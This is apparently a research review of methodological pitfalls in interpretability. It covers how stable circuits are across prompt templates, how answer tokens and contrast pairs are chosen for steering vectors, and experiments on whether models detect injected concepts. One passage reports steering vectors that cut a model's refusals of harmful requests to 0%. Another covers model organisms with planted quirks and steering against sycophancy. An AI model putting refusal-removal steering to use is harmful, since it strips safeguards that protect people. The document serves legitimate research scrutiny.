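Paraphrasing changed the circuits less than bootstrapping did in every row. The paper reports averages of 0.56 for bootstrapping and 0.80 for paraphrasing, but the bootstrapping average includes a third task, subject-verb agreement, that Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase. On the five rows above, the gap is wider, with averages of 0.43 and 0.80.

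These results are weak evidence that wording matters less than sampling. Circuits from a fresh dataset of the same size and kind should vary about as much as circuits from a bootstrapped one, but they were nearly as stable as circuits from paraphrases. On the indirect object task, Llama-3.2-1B's bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with about 15% for circuits from new data or paraphrases. Redrawing prompts shouldn't produce a difference that large, so the runs probably differed in something else, perhaps the size of the datasets. The paraphrase column is still informative by itself, because 0.64 to 0.89 is high for a measure this harsh. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 version of the same work for the claim that paraphrases can yield dramatically different circuits, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

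The results are unstable under resampling because each connection's score varies widely between prompts. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of every connection in GPT-2 small exactly, by patching each one, the standard deviation across prompts was typically about half the mean. With the faster gradient estimates, it often exceeded the mean.

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of wording in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They traced the circuits that Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B use to rate text from 1 to 5, then traced them again with reworded prompts. The three tasks were judging whether a sentence is grammatical, how similar two sentences are, and whether one sentence follows from another. The lighter rewording changed only the instruction, for example from "how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to "Rate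 the grammatical acceptability of this sentence". The heavier one also rephrased the question and renamed the labels in the prompt, so that "Sentence:" became "Input:".

As a baseline they split the original prompts into two halves at random, traced a circuit on each half, and measured how far the two agreed. These are the overlaps for the 100 highest-scoring connections, as percentages:

| Model and task | Two halves of the data | Instruction reworded | Labels renamed as well |
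|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 76 | 68 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity | 75 | 60 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, entailment | 62 | 74 | 48 |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 35 | 56 | 34 |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity | 77 | 59 | 46 |
| Gemma-3-12B, entailment | 65 | 54 | 43 |
| Average | 65 | 62 | 42 |

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that rewording the instruction changes a circuit about as much as resampling the data does. The averages support this conclusion, although the reworded circuit overlapped less than the two halves did in four of the six rows.

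This baseline is lenient because each half contained fewer than 100 prompt pairs and the two halves had no items in common. The rewording test kept the items and changed only the words around them, so the overlap should have been close to 100% if wording had no effect. An overlap of 62% means that light rewording changes the circuit about as much as swapping in a different small set of items.

Renaming the labels reduced the overlap in connections to within the 24% to 49% range that Feldhus and colleagues found between circuits for different grading tasks. The components overlapped more than the connections did. After the renaming, circuits built from the top 100 connections still shared 51% to 66% of their attention heads and other components with the originals.

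### Templates that differ in grammar

Wu and colleagues argue that "variance" in circuit discovery covers three separate problems. Resampling variance is the change in a circuit when the researcher draws new prompts from the same distribution. Rephrasing variance is the change in a circuit when the prompts use a different template. Sample-wise variance is the variation in a single circuit's faithfulness score across prompts. A circuit that is faithful on average may look very unfaithful on particular prompts.

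Their new method, CEAP, reduces only the resampling variance. Like EAP-IG, it moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in $K$ small steps and tracks each connection's activation $a$ along the way. Write $g_k$ for how strongly the output responds to that activation at step $k$. The two methods score the connection as

$$\text{EAP-IG: } (a_K - a_0)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k)$$

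EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total movement by the output's average response, while CEAP multiplies each step of the movement by the response at that step. Suppose an activation moves by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, and the output responds with strengths 1, 0 and 1. The connection changes the output by 2/3, which is the score CEAP gives it. EAP-IG scores it 5/3 × 2/3, or 1.11, and so ranks it above a connection that steadily changes the output by a total of 1. Wu and colleagues use a similar case to prove that EAP-IG can rank connections in the wrong order even in a simple sum, where CEAP cannot.

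They then drew four sets of 1,000 prompts for each task and compared the resulting circuits in two sizes of GPT-2 and two of Pythia, a family of open models built for research. Circuits from CEAP overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, but they were not consistently more faithful.

To measure rephrasing variance, Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from a mixture of templates, traced a separate circuit for each prompt, and compared every pair of circuits. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits shared much of their structure within a group but had almost no connections in common across groups. They also found that circuits depended on the template in Pythia-160M and on the other two tasks.

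But these templates differ in more than wording. One begins "The [noun] next to the [nouns]", and the verb has to agree with the first noun, so the model must carry information forward past a misleading noun. Another begins "The [nouns] said the [noun]", and the verb has to agree with the noun just before it, so the model can use the most recent word. The word that changes between the clean and corrupted prompts is also in a different position, so patching would highlight different connections even if the model had a single rule for agreement. A linguist would call both sentences subject-verb agreement, but it isn't obvious that a model should use the same parts for both.

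A circuit found on one prompt can reverse the model's preference on another. Wu and colleagues took the circuit for a prompt beginning "The senators like to watch television shows and" and used it on one beginning "The teachers the parents". The full model favoured plural verbs on the second prompt by 12 percentage points, but the senators' circuit favoured singular verbs by 22 points. The opposite swap had a much smaller effect. The teachers' circuit favoured plural verbs on the senators' prompt by 26 points, compared with 35 for the full model. The two circuits overlapped little, with a Jaccard index of 0.13.

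Circuits for the same task also differ between templates in models trained so that most of their weights are zero. Some researchers have trained such models because their circuits are smaller. Wu and colleagues tested a set of them on a coding task, closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Across templates, the circuits of models with sparse weights had an average Jaccard index of 0.31 to 0.34, compared with 0.37 for a comparable ordinary model. The overlap between templates rose as the weights became sparser, but so did the overlap between different tasks.

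Wu and colleagues consider the sample-wise variance mostly harmless. Faithfulness is the circuit's effect divided by the full model's effect, which is close to zero on some prompts. If the clean prompt shifts the full model's output by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.05, the circuit is off by only 0.04, but its faithfulness is 5 instead of the ideal 1. In their data, the prompts with the worst scores tended to be ones where the full model had a small effect. They recommend summing the effects over all prompts before dividing, so that such prompts don't dominate.

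### Name order or surface wording

The subject-verb templates change wording and structure together. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) varied them separately, using 15 wordings of the indirect object task (such as "While ..." and "Then, ..."), each in two name orders. The person who receives the object is named either first ("While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to") or second ("Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to").

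Their method traces a circuit from one run of the model on a single prompt. For each attention head, it looks for the smallest set of earlier contributions whose removal would stop the head attending where it does, then repeats the search for the heads that made those contributions. They grouped the resulting circuits by similarity, using an algorithm that had no information about which template each circuit came from.

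GPT-2 small's circuits split into two clusters, one for each name order, with no clear grouping by wording within either. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many smaller clusters that matched the wordings. The same 15 templates would therefore look nearly interchangeable to someone studying GPT-2 small and quite different to someone studying Pythia-160M. But while clustering shows that the variation follows the wording, it gives little information about the size of that variation, because circuits can cluster by template and still share most of their connections.

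Franco and colleagues also looked at why GPT-2 small's two clusters differ. The same head copies the right name to the output in both, but it receives different information. When the recipient comes second, four earlier heads mark that name with a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When the recipient comes first, that cue is useless, and the circuit relies on more general signs of repeated structure. A language model wrote these labels, so they are suggestive at best. If they are right, a list of the components in each circuit would not have shown the difference.

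### Testing a circuit on another variant

In the 136 comparisons mentioned earlier, Rai and colleagues tested whether a circuit found with one kind of prompt works on another, which overlap can't establish. They wrote 32 variants across four tasks: seven of indirect object identification, 17 of tracking which object is in which box, five of addition and three of completing a repeated sequence. Each variant had 600 prompts for finding the circuit and 200 for testing it. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, though not every model could do every task.

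For two variants $i$ and $j$, they compared how well each one's circuit did on $j$'s test prompts:

$$\text{shortfall} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

Here $f$ is faithfulness, $C_i$ is the circuit found with variant $i$, and $D_j$ is the test set for variant $j$. A shortfall counted as a failure when it was larger than the variation from resampling the test prompts.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
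|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Counting each direction separately, 172 of the 272 transfers (63%) succeeded. Any shortfall above the noise counted as a failure, so the 86 pairs that transferred in only one direction include small losses as well as large ones. One-way transfer would be expected if one variant requires everything the other does and something more. In Llama, for instance, a circuit that came mainly from sums of three numbers also worked on sums of two, but a circuit from sums of two failed on sums of three.

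Rai and colleagues use prompts that list eight objects and their boxes, then ask what is in one of the boxes. They single out a drop in Qwen, where the circuit found by asking about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The wording is the same in both cases, but the position of the answer differs, and the loss grew with the distance between the positions.

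Few of these variants are rewordings in the everyday sense. Rai and colleagues changed the syntax in some, such as from active to passive, but in others they added a third person or replaced names with single letters. Three quarters of the comparisons come from the box task. The results are therefore weaker evidence about phrasing than about tasks, and they suggest that what a researcher calls a single task may need several circuits.

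### Different connections, same computation

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found circuits that differ in structure but perform the same function. They varied only how common the words in the prompts were, keeping the prompt structure the same. The task was to copy from earlier in the sequence, so after A B C D ... A B C, the model should produce D. They filled the sequences with words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, plus a control mixture, and found three circuits per condition in each of five Pythia models, 75 in all.

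Circuits for different frequency bands overlapped almost as much as circuits for the same band found from separate draws of words. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.37 for different bands and 0.39 for the same band. Across the five models, the difference was statistically reliable but very small, ranging from 0.01 to 0.03. The low overlap between bands is therefore not enough to show that the circuits are specialised.

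To see what the extra connections do, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that all five conditions shared, added those that appeared for a single band, and measured how much accuracy improved on every band. The average improvement on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the improvement on the band the additions came from, whereas connections specialised for rare words should have helped mainly with rare words. A core of connections shared by most bands was enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest. Swapping internal activations between bands also left the computation intact.

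To check whether these tests can detect real differences, the researchers trained small models on an artificial task with two rules, one that copies from the prompt and one that ignores it and answers from memory. By knocking out components, they confirmed that six of the models used separate parts for each rule, and the tests detected the difference in those models. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement, which varied how common the subject noun was, gave the same result as the copying task.

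Transfer was not perfect. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, while circuits found with more common words were 72% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of what was in the others. That might explain some of the one-way transfers Rai and colleagues found, but it can't be the whole explanation because they compared circuits of equal size.

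### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments changed the prompts by different amounts. Rewording an instruction changed the judge circuits modestly. The larger effects come mostly from changes that are harder to call rewording. From least to most difficult to describe that way, these are renaming labels, reversing two names, moving the answer to the other end of a list, and changing which noun controls the verb. Pythia-160M is an exception, since its circuits grouped by surface wording alone.

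The studies also differ in whether they average over prompts. Méloux et al. and Feldhus et al. averaged each connection's score over a whole dataset before choosing a circuit, which smooths out the peculiarities of single prompts. Wu et al. and Franco et al. traced each prompt separately, so those peculiarities remain in their results.

The same model can also look very consistent or hardly consistent at all on the same task, depending on whether its circuits are built from whole components or single neurons. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) traced circuits for 1,000 examples of each of six tasks in five models, without rewording anything. When they built circuits from whole components, typically 89% of each example's circuit consisted of components that recurred in at least half of the examples. When they used single neurons, the figure was 4%.

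High overlap between components is also weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Li and Subramani used EAP-IG to find component circuits for different tasks, and the circuits for two tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. Knocking out another task's circuit hurt performance on a task nearly as much as knocking out its own. Circuits found for the same task with EAP-IG and a second method had an overlap of only 0.23, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Overlap didn't distinguish two-way from one-way transfer in Rai and colleagues' results either. The median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way.

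An overlap therefore needs a baseline from the same model, method and circuit size. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' largest model, the overlap of 0.37 between circuits for rare and common words is very weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because repeated searches within one band gave 0.39. The near-zero overlap between Wu and colleagues' two groups is more convincing, because circuits within each group overlapped substantially.

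### What follows for a claim built on one template

Suppose a researcher finds a circuit using only sentences like "The key next to the cabinets" and reports it as GPT-2 small's circuit for subject-verb agreement. Light rewording, such as replacing "next to" with "beside", may not weaken the claim much, since it is closer to what Feldhus and colleagues did to their instructions than to what Wu and colleagues did with their templates. A narrower claim, that the circuit handles agreement with a noun several words back, may well be correct. But subject-verb agreement also includes sentences in which the relevant noun comes last, and the evidence gives good reason to expect a different circuit for those.

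If a second team used rarer nouns and found different connections, that would not refute the first team. Bayat Makou and colleagues got different connections from repeated searches within a single frequency band, but the circuits did the same thing. The second team would have to show that the first team's circuit fails on the prompts with rarer nouns. It should also test its own circuit on the first team's prompts, because transfer that fails in one direction often succeeds in the other.

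Researchers have to choose templates that suit the model. Someone who learned from GPT-2 small that name order matters and wording doesn't, and who then tested Pythia-160M with two name orders and one wording, would have varied the wrong part of the prompt. Researchers also can't rely on intuition about which edits are harmless, since renaming "Sentence:" to "Input:" affected the judge circuits.

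None of these experiments measured how the shift from a steering vector or a contrast pair varies across paraphrases, so they don't supply a value of τ for claims about such shifts. For circuits, a researcher can test for variation across templates with little extra work by finding the circuit with one template, measuring its faithfulness on new prompts from that template and on prompts from several others, and comparing how much faithfulness drops in each case. The claim can extend to the other templates tested if faithfulness drops no more on them than on the new prompts from the original template, but it should name the original template if faithfulness drops much more.

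## Experiments that change the answer tokens or the contrast pairs

Besides wording the prompt, researchers choose which tokens to compare when scoring the result and, if they are building a steering vector, which prompts to contrast. Either choice can determine the result, though a paper may describe it in only a line or two.

### One set of logits, opposite conclusions

Suppose a researcher adds a steering vector for positive feeling while a model completes "The film was", and gets these invented logits:

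| Token | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| " good" | 14.0 | 13.6 |
| " bad" | 13.0 | 13.4 |
| " great" | 13.5 | 14.3 |
| " terrible" | 12.2 | 11.6 |

The logit difference falls from 1.0 to 0.2 when the answer tokens are " good" and " bad", so the vector seems to make the model more negative. It rises from 1.3 to 2.7 when they are " great" and " terrible", so the vector seems to work well. Both pairs are ordinary opposites, and a researcher who had seen all four rows could justify choosing either one.

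The researcher could instead add up the probabilities on each side:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{good})+p(\text{great})}{p(\text{bad})+p(\text{terrible})}$$

This rises only from 1.10 to 1.15. The vector mostly changed which positive word and which negative word were most likely, and barely changed the balance between positive and negative words. A sum is harder to bias through word choice than a single pair, but researchers still have to choose which words to include.

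Five synonyms, each written with or without a leading space and in three capitalisations, give 30 candidates on each side of the contrast. A researcher can then pick the best result from 900 possible pairs.

Some words are split into several tokens. The probability of such a word is the probability of its first token times the probability of each later token given the ones before it. Scoring only the first token is quicker, but other words may share that token, such as " un", which could begin "unhappy" or "unusual". Scoring the whole word avoids this problem, but it takes more computation and tends to give lower scores to words with more tokens, because their probabilities are products of more numbers below 1.

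### Letters, words and what the model actually writes

A multiple-choice question limits the answer tokens to the letters listed, but to give the right letter, a model has to know the answer and also connect it to that letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) separated these two abilities with a task that needs almost no knowledge. The prompt states that corn is yellow and asks what colour corn is. All ten models tested got every question right when they could write the colour, but some did poorly when they had to pick it from a list by its symbol. Someone who scored only the symbols might conclude that those models had failed to take in the colour.

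In the same work, first released in 2024, Wiegreffe and colleagues compared the usual A/B/C/D with 1/2/3/4 and Q/Z/R/X, moving the right answer through all four positions. They used the logit lens to track the symbols across layers on questions that the model answered correctly. When the options were Q, Z, R and X, Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B sometimes gave high logits to A, B, C and D first and switched to the actual options only in a late layer. A researcher who tracked only the logits for Q, Z, R and X would have missed this.

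Token choice may also account for part of a more surprising result. A function vector is a steering vector built from worked examples of a task, such as giving a word's antonym. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that function vectors built for 12 tasks often produce the right answer even when the logit lens cannot decode it at any layer. The gap is widest for naming a word's first letter. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering reached 96% accuracy on this task, while the right letter was among the lens's top ten tokens at most 4.7% of the time.

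The two figures use different scoring rules. The lens test checked for the letter without a leading space ("A"), although a prompt like "The first letter of apple is" would normally continue with " A". The steering test accepted the letter anywhere in the first three generated tokens, and by that looser rule the model was already right 27% of the time without steering. At the last layer the lens shows the model's own next-token scores, so it would have detected those correct answers if they had begun with the token without the space. This mismatch doesn't explain the gaps on other tasks, but it makes the widest gap weak evidence about how function vectors work.

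First-token logits can also differ from the answer a model goes on to write. A chat model may open with "Sure", and a reasoning model may write pages before answering, so the logits of " A" and " B" at the first position may describe an answer the model never gives. *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* compares ordinary chat models with reasoning models on 470 questions that invite cognitive biases, and reports that the measured rate of biased answers depended on the scoring method. The paper doesn't test first-token logits directly, but it does show the value of keeping the full responses, which allowed the researchers to rescore the final answers.

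### Looking for a concept among the top tokens

Researchers using the logit lens often print the top tokens at some layer and look for ones that fit the concept, instead of choosing the answer tokens in advance. If the list includes " pressure", " deep", " crew" and " vessel", someone who expects submarines will count all four, while someone who expects blood circulation could count all but " crew".

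Some tokens will look relevant by chance. If 2% of the vocabulary would pass as relevant to a broad concept, a random list of 100 tokens contains two relevant ones on average, and about 5% of such lists contain five or more. If the researcher looks at ten layers and reports the best, there is a 41% chance that at least one list has five or more, assuming the layers are independent. Related tokens such as " ship", " ships" and " Ship" also tend to appear together, so a single chance match can be counted three times.

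Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *The Model Organism Lottery* with model organisms, which are models trained to show a planted behaviour so that researchers can test whether interpretability methods detect it. Each of their small models had one of three quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. For the lens test, they took the difference in activations between the trained model and the original, read off the top 100 tokens, and added up the probabilities of those relevant to the quirk. They call this test "unblinded" because it scores the tokens directly against the known quirk.

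Two of their other tests were blinded. One used steering and the other used activation oracles, which are language models that describe another model's activations in words. In both, a language model that hadn't been told the quirk wrote a guess, and a separate judge compared it with the actual quirk.

To measure how much the unblinded test would detect in models without the relevant quirk, Szablewski and colleagues applied each quirk's judge to the models with the other quirks. For instance, the submarine judge scored tokens from the cake models. They used these results as a noise floor. When they compared models trained with and without unrelated data mixed in, the lens results often fell below the floor. For the activation oracles, the floor was too low to be visible in the charts. Blinding may partly explain this difference, but the two methods also differ in many other ways.

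The control isn't perfect for these quirks, since a token like " recipe" could count for both cakes and Italian food. It also depends on the judge applying the same standard to every list, but a researcher reading their own results may be generous only with the list they care about. Even a consistent standard can be wrong. For Nadaf's first-letter vector in the base version of Llama, about 82% of the top tokens counted as relevant to the task because they were single characters, but they were not the correct letters.

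A blinded version of the lens test could go like this:

1. Fix the layers, the input text and the length of the lists before looking at any tokens.
2. Make lists from the model under study and from control models without the concept, then remove the labels and shuffle them.
3. Ask a person or a language model that doesn't know the concept to write a guess for each list.
4. Ask a second judge, who knows the concept but not where each list came from, whether each guess matches it.
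5. Compare the match rate for the real lists with the rate for the controls.

If the researcher wants to report the best of several layers, the control lists need to go through the same search.

### What else differs between the two sides of a pair

Since any average difference between the two sides of the contrast pairs ends up in the steering vector, a rough model of it is

$$v = \delta_{\text{concept}} + \delta_{\text{format}} + \delta_{\text{length}} + \text{noise}$$

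Adding more contrast pairs reduces noise but doesn't remove systematic differences between the two sets of prompts. If the polite prompts average 20 tokens and the rude ones 12, the measured effect of politeness will still include any effect of length, even with a thousand pairs.

Answer labels can enter the vector in the same way. If the flattering answer is always option A, the vector will include a preference for "A". Researchers can cancel this out by shuffling the options. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that steering worked more easily towards some answer positions and tokens than others. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) checks vectors that appear to repair faulty reasoning by trying them on rules the model already applies correctly. Often the vector had only pushed the model towards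 one label, so the model made new mistakes on these rules when the other label was correct.

Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, changed the contrast prompts and measured how much steering then reduced unwanted behaviour in Gemma-2-2B. Their method steers at several layers at once, using internal features that are active together more often on prompts with the unwanted behaviour than on the contrast prompts. The toxicity score is a classifier's probability that the model's text is toxic. The sycophancy score is the probability of the multiple-choice answer that agrees with the user's stated opinion. Similarity is the cosine between the new steering vector and the original, where 1 means the same direction.

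| Contrast prompts | Toxicity reduction | Similarity | Sycophancy reduction | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 0.167 | 1.00 | 0.070 | 1.00 |
| Fresh sample from the same source | 0.191 | 0.94 | 0.014 | 0.45 |
| Wikipedia text | 0.170 | 0.65 | 0.000 | 0.33 |
| General web text | 0.118 | 0.60 | 0.000 | 0.35 |
| New random split of all prompts (average of two) | 0.175 | 0.83 | 0.073 | 0.77 |

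Toxicity steering still worked after every change. The sycophancy prompts are multiple-choice questions, unlike anything in ordinary text, so the comparison captures every difference between a multiple-choice question and an article. Saadatinia and colleagues conclude that the method cannot isolate sycophancy unless both sides of the contrast have the same format. Each result uses the best of several steering strengths. With the two unmatched contrasts, the model's fluency score was exactly the same as without steering, so the best strength was probably zero.

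The fresh sample's result is harder to explain, because the sample came from the same source as the original contrasts. The sycophancy reduction still fell by 80%, to below the 0.02 that Saadatinia and colleagues treat as noise in their main experiments. Random variation between test prompts probably isn't the cause, because an effect of 0.057 in the main experiment had a 95% lower bound of 0.054. The new random splits gave a reduction of 0.073, so resampling doesn't always shrink the effect. Matching the format seems necessary for reducing sycophancy, but it isn't always enough.

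Fixing one mismatch in a contrast pair can create another. To study how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses harmful requests, Saadatinia and colleagues used the same request on both sides of each pair and added an instruction to comply on one side. The topic now matches, but the sides differ in length as well as in the instruction. Their steering vectors cut refusals from 89% to 0%, while an older steering method at the same nominal strength left them at 92%. But the older method contrasted harmful prompts with harmless ones, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the new method rather than the new pairs.

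### Function vectors and templates shared between tasks

Nadaf's work on function vectors began with a smaller study whose main finding didn't hold up. Nadaf built vectors for three tasks (antonyms, capitalising a word and reversing the sentiment of a sentence) with eight templates each, then tested whether a vector from one template worked on another. Across the three tasks, the more alike two templates' vectors were, the worse they transferred, with a correlation of −0.57 in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Within single tasks, the correlation was −0.15, −0.10 and +0.25. The pooled trend came from differences between the tasks. The vectors for capitalising and sentiment closely resembled one another but almost never worked, even on their own templates, while the antonym vectors were less alike and worked 57% of the time.

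The tasks also shared template wordings, so their vectors could look similar because of the wording. For the larger study, Nadaf wrote 96 templates, eight for each of 12 tasks, with none shared between tasks. Every template names its task, as in "The plural of {X} is" or "antonym({X}) =". Across six models, the pooled correlation now ranged from −0.20 to +0.13. After accounting for task, the similarity of two vectors explained at most about one more percentage point of the variation in transfer. The number of tasks had also quadrupled, so the new templates may not account for the whole change.

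With 56 ordered pairs of templates per task, the study covers 4,032 transfers. These are some of the results for the base version of Llama:

| Task | Accuracy on the same template | Accuracy on other templates | Range over the eight templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | 85% | 89% | 16–100% |
| Past tense | 89% | 79% | 62–100% |
| Antonym | 74% | 74% | 10–92% |
| Capital city | 67% | 63% | 22–88% |
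| English to Spanish | 83% | 66% | 56–94% |
| Capitalise | 41% | 35% | 0–90% |

Moving to another template lowered accuracy by an average of 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model. Transfer between similar styles of template, such as two questions, was no better than transfer between different styles. Each accuracy is the best over many layers and steering strengths, so it is probably too high. The drops in accuracy are less affected, because both accuracies in each comparison were selected this way.

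The last column matters more to someone who uses a single template. A capitalising vector built and tested with "{X} in uppercase is" never worked, while one built and tested with "The uppercase version of {X} is" worked 90% of the time. Based on the first study's one set of prompts, Nadaf had suggested that capitalising fails because it operates on characters, which a single direction might not capture, and had predicted an accuracy of 0 to 5% in the second study. The new templates gave 41% in the same model.

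In the redesigned contrast pairs, one side has five worked examples before the question and the other has none, so the two sides differ greatly in length and format. Every test prompt also names its task. A vector that carried only the instruction "answer now, in one word" might therefore raise accuracy on any template and seem to transfer perfectly. Giving the second side five examples with scrambled answers would make the two sides more alike. Adding the antonym vector to the plural prompts would also be a useful test. If it raises accuracy as much as the plural vector does, it isn't specific to antonyms.

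### Judging a choice of tokens or pairs

A reader needs the exact strings, including spaces and capitals, and the rule used to select them. "The most likely positive and negative adjectives without steering" is a rule that someone else can apply. In the film example, it gives " good" and " bad", with a shift of −0.8. The reader also needs the alternatives the researcher tried and the result for each, here +1.4 for " great" and " terrible" and +0.05 for the sums. A reader can see from all three numbers, but not from the +1.4 alone, that the vector changes the choice of words more than the sentiment.

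The rule for contrast pairs should specify what the two sides share, and the paper should give the average length and format of each side. At least one alternative contrast should keep the format and change the content, since the fresh sample in CircuitSteer revealed a weakness that was not visible in the original set. Researchers should also list the pairs they discarded. If they no longer remember how many there were, they should say so, and readers should treat the reported shift as the largest of an unknown number of shifts.

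## A disputed case: does a shift towards "yes" show that a model detects an injected concept?

Since October 2025, researchers have argued over whether a language model can detect a steering vector added to its own activations. Several groups have run versions of the same experiment and reached opposite conclusions. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the prompt, control question, scale or model they chose.

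### Asking Claude about injected concepts

The experiment comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, first released in October 2025. Lindsey built a steering vector for a concept, such as text in capital letters, from two prompts, one with the concept and one without it. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials, then added the vector to the activations at one layer and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

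Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. Choosing the best setting inflates that rate, but Lindsey claimed only that models can sometimes do this, and stressed that they usually fail.

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspection if it meets four conditions. It must be accurate, must depend causally on the state, must not come from reading the model's own earlier output, and must draw on some internal recognition of the state. The last condition is the hardest to test. A model pushed towards the word "love" might complete "I am thinking about" with "love" without having recognised anything. A yes-or-no question makes this less likely, because a vector for "love" would not obviously make the token "yes" more probable. Lindsey still treats the answer as only indirect evidence of recognition.

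An injection could still shift a model towards "yes" without the model detecting it, because disturbing the activations may make the model less sure of everything, including its usual "no". Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors while asking control questions whose answer is plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The injections did not make the models answer "yes" to these more often. Most of the later argument is about which control questions to ask and how to measure the answers.

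### From 0.15% to 53%

Vogel (2025), in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, tried the experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding model. When asked whether anything had been injected, the model answered no. Vogel then compared the probabilities of " yes" and " no" right after the words "The answer is", with and without an injection.

Vogel steered the model only during the opening message and a preset reply, then removed the vector before asking the question. A language model stores intermediate results for text it has already processed and reuses them when it processes new text, so any effect of the injection on the answer had to pass through those stored results.

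Injecting "cat" raised the probability of " yes" from 0.150% to 0.522%, and injecting "bread" raised it to 0.193%. Vogel then added a document to the opening message. It explained how information flows through a model, stated that models can introspect, and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, "cat" raised the probability from 0.757% to 53.1%, and "bread" raised it to 20.2%.

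The document's length, and not just its content, could have helped, because a longer message gives the researcher more tokens to inject over. Vogel replaced the document with the same number of tokens of lorem ipsum, a meaningless filler text, and the probability under injection reached only 4.2%. A prompt that kept the document but misstated where the injection was, which Vogel had first used by mistake while debugging, gave 22.3%. Vogel took these results as evidence that length was not the whole explanation.

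### The same results in log-odds

The four prompts start from different probabilities, and one commenter on the post suggested comparing logits instead. Vogel published only percentages, so the log-odds in this table were calculated from them for this report. The log-odds are the logit difference between " yes" and " no".

| Prompt | P(yes), no injection | P(yes), "cat" injected | Log-odds, no injection | Log-odds, "cat" injected | Shift |
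|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.150% | 0.522% | −6.50 | −5.25 | +1.3 |
| Explanatory document | 0.757% | 53.1% | −4.88 | +0.13 | +5.0 |
| Document, wrong location | 3.296% | 22.3% | −3.38 | −1.25 | +2.1 |
| Lorem ipsum | 0.020% | 4.199% | −8.52 | −3.13 | +5.4 |

Measured in percentage points, the document's effect is about 12 times that of the filler. In log-odds the filler matches it.

The shifts of +5.0 and +5.4 are too close to rank the two prompts. All eight log-odds lie within 0.02 of a multiple of 0.125, which is the spacing between the values a common 16-bit number format can store for logits between 16 and 32. If the model's logits were stored in that format, each could be off by about 0.06, and a shift calculated from four of them could be off by up to 0.25. Rounding can't explain why both shifts are so much larger than the plain prompt's +1.3.

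The percentages differ so much because the prompts change how likely " yes" is before any injection. The document raises the starting log-odds from −6.5 to −4.9, and the filler lowers them to −8.5. Adding 5 logits brings −4.9 to roughly even odds, but it brings −8.5 only to −3.5, a probability of about 3%.

Both scales are legitimate. Percentages show whether the model will give the right answer, while log-odds show how much the injection shifts the answer towards " yes", whatever the starting point. The document improves the percentages, but the log-odds give no sign that its content makes the model more sensitive to the injection than filler of the same length does.

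The wrong-location result holds on both scales. The wrong-location prompt differs from the document prompt in only one sentence, but its shift is +2.1, compared with +5.0 for the document prompt.

### Control questions in log-odds

Vogel also asked 16 control questions in the long prompt with the document, after dropping any for which the unsteered model gave " yes" more than a 1% chance. Injecting "cat" raised the average probability of " yes" from 0.001% to 0.005%, which Vogel reported as no significant shift.

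A rise from 0.001% to 0.005% is about +1.6 in log-odds. The published figures have only one significant digit, so the true value could be between about +1.2 and +2.3. The shift for "bread" is about +1.1. These numbers are rough because a few questions with relatively high probabilities can dominate an average like this.

With the document, the detection question shifted by 5.0 and the control questions by perhaps 1.6, so most of the effect remains after subtracting the control. With the plain prompt, the shift was only +1.3. This was the finding that started the investigation, but it is no larger than the shift on control questions about breathing underwater. Vogel did not run the control questions with the plain prompt, so an exact comparison isn't possible, but such a small shift is weak evidence of detection by itself.

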